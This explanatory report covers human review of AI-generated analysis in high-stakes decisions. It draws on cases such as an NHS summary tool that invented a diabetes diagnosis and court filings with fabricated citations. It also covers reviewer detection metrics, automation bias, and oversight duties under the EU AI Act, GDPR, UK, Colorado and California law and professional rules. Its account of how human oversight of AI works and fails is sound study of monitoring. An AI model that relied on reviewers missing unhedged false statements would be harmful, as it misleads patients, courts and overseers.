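# Human review of AI-generated analysis in high-stakes decisions: responsibilities and error detection

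## What does it mean for a person to review AI-generated analysis?

Human review of AI-generated analysis means having a person check an AI system's output before, or soon after, someone acts on it. Hospitals, law firms, banks, employers and government offices use AI systems to summarise records, draft opinions and recommend decisions. Laws, professional rules and AI companies' own terms often require a human check. Researchers and regulators also call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who propose such oversight typically don't specify what it involves.

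*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. At about the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, his general practice had filed a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. The summary did not mention tonsillitis but listed chest pain and shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and several medicines with their doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

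Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that someone at the practice reviews every document before filing it. In this case, the reviewer had noticed the mistakes and started correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The error was discovered when a nurse asked the patient about his diabetes at a routine blood test.

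### The people and the material

AI-generated analysis is output of an AI system that states findings, reasons or a recommendation on which a person may act. The London summary qualifies because it contained a diagnosis, although nobody had asked the tool for one, and the screening invitation apparently followed from that diagnosis. The reviewer is the person who checks the analysis. Often the reviewer also makes the decision, as when a radiologist looks at a scan with the AI system's markings on it and then writes the diagnosis. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, warn that someone in this double role has less distance from the process because they are part of running it.

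Besides the reviewer, two organisations are involved, usually called the provider and the deployer, the terms used in the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the London case, Anima Health was the provider and the general practice was the deployer. The provider may not have built the underlying model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report* that an AI system combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software, and that one company's product often runs on another company's model.

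A high-stakes decision is one where a mistake can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood, finances or legal rights. Diagnoses, court filings, loan refusals, dismissals and benefit decisions are the standard examples.

Primary evidence is the records, images, documents or law on which the analysis is supposed to rest. For the London summary, that would have been the hospital's own paperwork. An unhedged error is a false or unsupported statement worded as confidently as the true ones around it. The London summary described the angina as "likely" but mentioned the diabetes without any such qualifier, and the mention of diabetes led to a letter.

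### What the reviewer can still change

Organisations place the reviewer at different points in the process, and the placement limits what the reviewer can do about an error.

When review comes before the decision, nothing takes effect until the reviewer has acted. Baum and Laux call this a gate. The reviewer can correct the analysis, reject it, ask for more evidence or decide the opposite. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even when the signature is pure routine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

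In review on appeal, the reviewer re-examines a decision that has already taken effect because someone objected to it. The reviewer can reverse or replace the decision for that person, but cannot give back the months without treatment or income. Appeals also do not reach people who never object, some of whom will not know that there is anything to object to. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported findings from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, on tools that listen to consultations and write the notes. Patients were often the ones who noticed the mistakes, and the watchdog warned that errors may stay in the record if the patient does not catch them.

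In monitoring, a person watches a stream of decisions that go ahead by default. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch that can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. Whether the person can change a decision depends on whether they see it before it takes effect. Someone watching live may be able to stop an individual output, while someone reading last week's logs can only change future ones, by adjusting settings or having the system retrained. If an organisation holds a batch of decisions for a week until a person has read them, that person can still change every one despite the delay.

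Requiring a reviewer's approval and allowing a veto can look similar, but they have different results when the reviewer is away. Baum and Laux discuss an older scale of automation levels that includes both. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves, so nothing happens until the reviewer returns. At level 6, the computer allows a limited time for a veto, then carries out its suggestion if the reviewer hasn't responded.

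Monitoring can catch faults that case-by-case review misses because they show only in the aggregate. A thousand loan refusals may reveal a pattern against one group even if each refusal looks reasonable on its own. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend layers of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on an individual patient, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the model's performance, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports.

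### Four outcomes and two rates

Whatever the arrangement, the output is right or wrong and the reviewer either lets it stand or does not.

| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Right output accepted | Right output rejected |
| **Output is wrong** | Wrong output accepted | Wrong output caught |

Each row gives one rate. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones, so rewording a correct sentence without altering its truth does not count. Because detection requires correction, the London summary counts as a miss even though the reviewer had seen what was wrong with it.

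*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, in which doctors reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82 percent) but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27 percent). The trial's raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the final physician-facing records, so the missed errors appear to have been mostly minor. Still, the doctors' detection rate was three times as high for one kind of error as for the other, and a single overall figure for how well doctors check AI would hide that difference. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but as Yesil points out, the amount of editing doesn't measure the errors nobody noticed. It also doesn't show whether some of the edits made a correct statement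 wrong.

The detection rate alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) deals with this by borrowing from signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as picking out a faint tone from noise. Write $H$ for the share of errors corrected and $FA$ for the share of true statements changed. The reviewer's ability to tell errors from true statements is then

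$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Take a reviewer who corrects 90 percent of errors but also spoils half of the true statements. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.3. A colleague who corrects only 70 percent of errors and spoils 10 percent of the true statements reaches about 1.8. The colleague misses more errors and is nonetheless the better judge of which statements are wrong. The difference in their catches comes from a separate quantity, the criterion, which is how much suspicion a reviewer needs before changing something:

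$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The first reviewer's criterion is about −0.6 and the colleague's is about 0.4. A lower value means the reviewer is more willing to make changes. Telling people to be more careful may lower their criterion without making them better at telling errors from correct work. They would then catch more errors but also spoil more work that was correct.

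Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An organisation can arrange this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. In ordinary work, the correct answer may be disputed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses counting plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, sometimes by enough to change the diagnosis. A reviewer who overrules the AI system on such a cell may be making an error, correcting one, or applying a slightly different version of the professional standard.

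### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on wrong output. In the Healthwatch findings, one scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and a patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. An omission error occurs when the reviewer misses something because the system did not mention it. Another scribe's summary did not mention that the consultant had told a patient to ask for their migraine medicine on repeat prescription. A reviewer can in principle find false sentences by checking each one against the evidence, but to find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the consultation and work out what the note should contain.

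Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, or to discount evidence against it. In the case of Gitau's plasma cells, a model gives a cell a 52 percent probability of being a plasma cell and 48 percent of being a precursor B-cell, but the software displays only "plasma cell". A hurried pathologist who had doubts about the cell but drops them on seeing the label shows automation bias. The software also didn't display the probabilities, which would have justified those doubts. The usefulness of displaying the 52 percent would have depended on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the cells it marks with 70 percent confidence are what it reported.

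Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. A lawyer who files a brief with an invented precedent from an AI draft has over-relied. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the opposite example, a doctor whose rejection of an accurate AI-generated diagnosis may lead to the patient's death. Both terms describe behavior, whereas automation bias is a tendency that may cause it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other influences on whether people rely on a system, including the wish to save time or reduce workload, so a reviewer can over-rely on software without particularly trusting it.

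Some experiments define over-reliance more narrowly, which matters when comparing their results. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants answer before seeing the AI system's advice, and over-reliance means switching from a correct answer to follow wrong advice. This definition excludes people who were already wrong and then accepted wrong advice, because the advice did not cause their mistake.

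### Why a false sentence looks like a true one

Most AI systems that write summaries and opinions contain a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model learned these probabilities by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that this text had no labels marking statements as true or false. In medical notes a dose tends to follow the name of a drug, so the model can supply a dose in the proper units and format for a drug the patient has never taken. The same computation produces the grammar, tone, professional vocabulary and any statement of certainty, whether the content is true or invented.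 *PatchLens* (2026), which explains language models to non-experts, gives the example of a "99%" that the model generated right beside a wrong fact.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes how a model can develop an internal signal of truth, though a reviewer who has only the finished text cannot see it. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model predicts the next word better if it tracks whether the preceding text is true. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nothing in the generating process separates true continuations from false ones. This comes close to saying that truth leaves no trace inside the model, which would be too strong a conclusion.

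### Two reasons for requiring review

Human review is meant to catch errors and to keep an identifiable person answerable for the decision, which means that person made it, can give reasons for it and can face the consequences. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces similar roles to different fields: preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, and authorising consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

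A review arrangement can assign responsibility without catching errors, or the reverse. An official who must click "approve" on several hundred AI recommendations a day is named on every decision but has almost no chance of finding a mistake. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm and creates an illusion of control. An audit team that samples a system's decisions each month and has the provider fix whatever it finds may reduce errors a good deal, yet an applicant whose claim was wrongly refused may find no one responsible for the decision. "Meaningful human review" is meant to serve both purposes. It means review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, who does not simply adopt the output, though statutes define it differently.

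Naming a reviewer does not settle who should answer for an error. Gitau considers the question legally and philosophically unresolved in AI-assisted diagnosis, where the clinician, the developer and the institution might each be answerable. In the London case, Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

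## What do general laws require of human reviewers and the organisations that appoint them?

Laws that apply across industries place the duty of human review on organisations, not on the individual reviewer. (The professional duties of lawyers and doctors are separate, as is compensation for people harmed by an error.)

The European Union's AI Act and a new Colorado statute require organisations to provide for human review. In EU and UK data protection law, and in California's privacy rules, human involvement matters mainly because enough of it exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions. This gives organisations a reason to put someone's name on a decision nobody examined, so much of the legal argument is about what counts as involvement.

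### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover the systems it classes as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety legislation already covers. Many medical devices qualify this way. A system can also qualify if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and asylum. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

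Article 14 deals with human oversight and binds mainly the provider. It is largely a design rule: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

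- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Article 14 specifies what the overseer must be able to do, but it does not generally require anyone to open the applicant's file or approve each output before it takes effect. A deployer could have the reviewer approve each decision first or monitor decisions as they are made, and either arrangement could satisfy the article if it suits the risk.

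The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where someone can lose their liberty because of a false match. Article 12 of the Act also requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified the result, which it does not require for high-risk systems in general.

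The deployer's main duty under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act is to choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised, and to give them the support they need. The Act does not specify how much time this support must include. An employer arguably fails to provide it if a recruiter has the power to overrule a screening tool but is given too many applications to read.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly beforehand. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products under existing safety legislation. An Annex III system already on the market before its date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so a private employer could still be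 using a screening tool in 2029 that Article 14 has never covered. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

### Enforcing awareness of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty attached to it can be enforced in its current form.

One problem is that Article 14 places the duty to foster awareness of automation bias only on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets the workload, trains the staff and influences how tired they get. Research links all of these to automation bias, but Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers must also foster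 awareness as far as they control the causes. They also expect some providers to treat a warning in the manual as enough, but they reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Proving whether reviewers were aware of automation bias is even harder, because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator would probably have to infer a lack of awareness from signs that the bias had occurred. One accepted error is rarely enough evidence, since attentive reviewers also make mistakes. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but re-enacting a hospital's or a bank's review process that way would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. An expert might examine what the reviewers had been told about the bias, or check time stamps for decisions made too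 quickly.

It may also be unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In one of their examples, a provider states that its hiring tool treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the tool fails its provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, because with numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold either, as courts there have relied more on context than on statistics. If the overseer lets the selection stand, it is hard to say whether that was automation bias or a defensible judgment.

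The argument is strongest for disputes over a single decision and for questions of fairness, and weaker for factual errors across a large caseload. A deployer that uses seeded errors has many decisions to examine and knows the right answer to each, which deals with both problems. But Article 14 does not require such a test, and a regulator that investigates after the harm can't produce the test results retrospectively.

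Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act names automation bias but not the opposite error, in which overseers wrongly reject correct output. A provider worried about automation bias might design its system to make overseers suspicious, which could lead them to override correct results more often. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whose results were changed.

### EU data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

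The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so it already governs many of the decisions that the AI Act will cover later. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the examples of refusing credit online and rejecting a job applicant without human intervention. The duty to respect this right falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how the data are processed, which will usually be the deployer.

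The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Human review can therefore take a case outside Article 22 if it happens before the decision, and it serves afterwards as a remedy for people whose cases the article covers.

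Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person click a button. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, such token involvement is not enough. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

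In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency to explain it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

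The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had a gap in protection. The rules on automated decisions would have required the lender to explain the score, but it might not have had the information, and they would not have required an explanation from the agency, which did.

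A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs the refusal. The judgment also extends responsibility to the organisation that produced the score, even though it never dealt with the applicant. How heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it remains open. A lender that regularly approves people with low scores after reading their files is in a different position from the one the German court described.

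### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A writes meaningful review into the legislation itself by defining a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

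The consequences are milder than in the EU. UK organisations may now take most significant decisions by automated means alone, provided they give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (Article 22C). Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

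The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had already set out criteria in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must take an active part and not routinely apply the recommendation, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. They must weigh and interpret it, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. The ICO issued draft guidance on automated decisions under the new articles in March 2026.

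In the regulator's recruitment case, a manager only glances at the candidates marked "red" before rejecting them. Even if the manager is an experienced recruiter with full authority to interview anyone, they have not assessed these candidates, so the system has in effect made the decision. Reading the other applications carefully would not change this, because Article 22A concerns human involvement in each decision. The employer would therefore owe the rejected candidates the Article 22C safeguards, including a proper review by a person if a candidate asks for one.

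### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

A Colorado law defines meaningful human review in detail. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 AI act and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

The law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, meaningful human review means review by an individual whom the deployer designates, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That individual must also:

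- consider "relevant, available primary evidence";
- have training to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

The reviewer does not need access to source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The developer (roughly equivalent to the "provider" in the AI Act) must give deployers the system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for the review. For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance.

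A person has the right to this review after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a dismissal or materially worse terms. Within 30 days the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain the person's rights. The person may then request review and reconsideration, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define that phrase, and requires the attorney general to clarify the section by rule before it takes effect. On its wording, the limit affects whether and how far a deployer must offer a review, but does not allow a cursory review to count as meaningful because a thorough one would have cost too much.

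Some of the highest-stakes uses fall outside these provisions. They do not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to most decisions by health-care organisations under the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, although decisions about those organisations' own employees remain covered. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The act also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. The London patient's summary shows how easily a tool could lose that exclusion, since one used for summaries produced a diagnosis. A similar exemption in another clause does not apply if the system produces a classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

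The attorney general's October draft rules for the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act would presume that a system's output materially influenced a decision whenever the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it is consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply to a reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently.

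The statistical point is sound. If a system and an independent reviewer each get 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 percent of cases ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$) even if neither influences the other. But the draft lets the deployer rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The deployer holds the records of the review and the rejected applicant does not, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the deployer.

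Crenshaw also argues that the draft's rule on meaningful review is too prescriptive, because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits much of the definition, which also requires the reviewer to look at the primary evidence and not default to the output. In earlier comments on when the act should apply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the test should be the practical ability to override, not how often anyone does so. A low override rate is indeed ambiguous, since it could come from an excellent system or an inattentive reviewer, but knowing that the reviewer can override does not show which is the case.

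The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026.

### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, but human review has nearly the opposite function in them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a system counts as ADMT in California only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

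A business that reviews every decision this way avoids the ADMT rules, but reviewing the output does not by itself exempt a business from Colorado's law. In an example from the first draft rules, which the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published in August, an employer's system does not recommend a software developer for promotion, and two people review that output. The employer must still tell the developer about the system and explain her rights.

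A California business whose human review does not meet the required standard must notify people before using the system. It must also either let them opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for systems that only assess ability to perform in an admission or hiring decision, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, whereas Colorado's rules have no size limit and cover nonprofits.

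California therefore gives businesses an incentive to examine each case before deciding it, while Colorado guarantees a fuller review afterwards, but only to people who receive an adverse outcome and ask for one.

### Where a signature is not enough

The table compares the five regimes. For the EU and UK data protection rules, the entries on authority, competence and evidence come from the regulators' guidance, not the legislation.

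| | Authority | Competence | Evidence consulted | Timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Competence, training and support | Not specified | While the system is in use; before any action on a biometric match | System logs, kept by deployers for at least six months |
| **EU GDPR** | Change the decision | Competence to change it | All relevant data | Before the decision, or afterwards as a safeguard | No set form, but the organisation must be able to show compliance |
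| **UK Articles 22A to 22D** | Go against the recommendation | Competence to weigh and interpret it | All available input data and other relevant factors | Before the decision, or afterwards as a safeguard | No set form, but the organisation must be able to show compliance |
| **Colorado** | Approve, modify or override the decision | Training to conduct the review | Relevant, available primary evidence | After an adverse outcome, on request | At least three years |
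| **California** | Make or change the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Before the decision, or on appeal | Not part of the involvement test |

Suppose the manager in the ICO's case signs every rejection personally. Under the GDPR, the signature would be a token gesture, and the rejections would be unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. In the UK, they could be lawful, but only with the Article 22C safeguards. In California, the manager would fail the second part of the test because they analysed nothing, so the system would count as ADMT and the employer would have to give notice of it. The hiring exception might still exempt the employer from offering an opt-out or an appeal.

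In Colorado, the manager's sign-off on the rejection matters less, because the right to meaningful review begins after the rejection. If a candidate asks for that review and the manager only glances at the red mark again, the employer has failed on two counts, because the manager has not considered the primary evidence and has defaulted to the output. The statutory definition does not prevent the employer from giving the review to the same manager. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the August draft as reinforcing the independence of the review, which might make that harder.

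A breach is least certain under the AI Act, even once its duties apply. Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a glance followed by a signature does not in itself breach it. A regulator would have to show that the provider's design made proper oversight impracticable, or that the employer had not given the manager the training, authority or support that Article 26 requires. Time stamps showing two seconds per rejection would help to show this, particularly if the manager had several hundred applications to clear that day.

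## What must lawyers, doctors and other professionals check before they sign?

Professional rules place the duty of review on the individual who signs, whereas general laws place it on organisations. A lawyer who signs a court filing, or a doctor who signs a clinical note, adopts its content as their own, regardless of who or what drafted it. This principle is much older than AI and already applied to research done by trainees.

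Lawyers must verify the authorities they cite, whether or not they use AI. The Nebraska Supreme Court applied this duty on 4 December 2026, in a criminal appeal where a lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the citations came from, but denied that generative AI had written that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments built on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined how the citations originated, because the duty applies either way.

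### Competence, candour and supervision

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), in which the duties of competence, candour and supervision matter most here. Under the duty of competence, lawyers must have the knowledge and preparation their work calls for. Under the duty of candour, they must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any they have made. Under the duty of supervision, partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and assistants under them follow the rules.

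In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion that applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become AI experts. Before filing anything, they must review the output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. Managers should set clear policies on AI use and train their staff.

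Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify to be competent depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. This allowance is risky because good experience may only mean that the lawyer missed the tool's mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they retrieve real documents before writing an answer. Newer tools may do better.

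In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware case, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) treats candour and reasonable inquiry as duties that a lawyer cannot delegate, whether to a paralegal or an AI program. The duty of candour still applies after someone points out an error. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed what the courts had decided. Looking up the case names would not have revealed the problem, because the cases were real.

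### The US federal rule on signed filings

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the signature its legal effect. By presenting a filing, a lawyer or unrepresented party certifies, among other things, that its legal contentions are warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A general order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2025) adds that lawyers are responsible for a filing whether or not generative AI drafted any of it.

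The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explains in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* that judges apply the standard objectively, so an honest belief that the citations were real does not protect the lawyer. Judges also assess compliance as of the moment of signing, so a later correction can reduce the penalty but cannot undo the breach.

Judges differ in how much credit they give for a correction. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case in which a firm promptly acknowledged two fake citations and took remedial steps that satisfied the court. The Daily Record (2026) reported that a federal judge in Maryland refused to consider a mostly corrected brief because lawyers "are not entitled to a second bite at the apple".

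Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for a breach by its partners, associates or employees, unless the circumstances are exceptional. In Brinsa's case the court did not sanction the firm, which had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. After a federal prosecutor in North Carolina filed a brief with fabricated quotations, a magistrate judge summoned the leaders of his office to explain why the whole office should not be jointly responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*. The order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) publicly reprimanded the prosecutor, who had by then left the office. The judge thought heavier sanctions would ordinarily be justified, but took into account the professional consequences the prosecutor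 had already suffered.

### The Ayinde judgment in England

In June 2025, the High Court gave the leading English judgment, *Ayinde*, on two cases heard together. In one, a barrister for a homeless man suing a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the court did not accept her explanation of where the cases came from. In the other, a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

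The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check it against authoritative sources before using it in their work. The judges considered this duty no different from that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. They referred the lawyers to their regulators and listed the court's other powers, which range from public admonition to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

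People can now rely on AI-generated analysis without having chosen to use an AI tool, because an internet search can return an AI response. In November 2026 two High Court judges called a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a nonexistent precedent "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, as quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

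Checking cannot fix some AI-generated documents. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement tear-jerking enough to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A statement is supposed to be the witness's own evidence, and verifying each fact would not have made it so.

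### How the duties divide within a team

Several lawyers often sign the same filing. A lawyer from another state usually needs local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court, who may not have drafted any of the filing.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), considered the conduct of five lawyers who signed two briefs in a patent case. One had used generative AI for research and drafting and had not verified the results. A second had written first drafts of some sections of one brief, and a third had worked mainly on a separate response. The lead lawyer had not looked at either brief. Local counsel received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but checked no citations because none stood out to him.

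He would have had to look for several kinds of error. One cited case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal over which the judge who wrote the sanctions order had presided. Other citations were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or held something close to the opposite. In one instance the legal proposition was correct, but the quotation came from a different judgment. Checking a citation therefore means confirming at least that the authority exists, that it contains the quoted words, and that it supports the point. Local counsel read the brief attentively, but reading the brief alone cannot confirm any of these.

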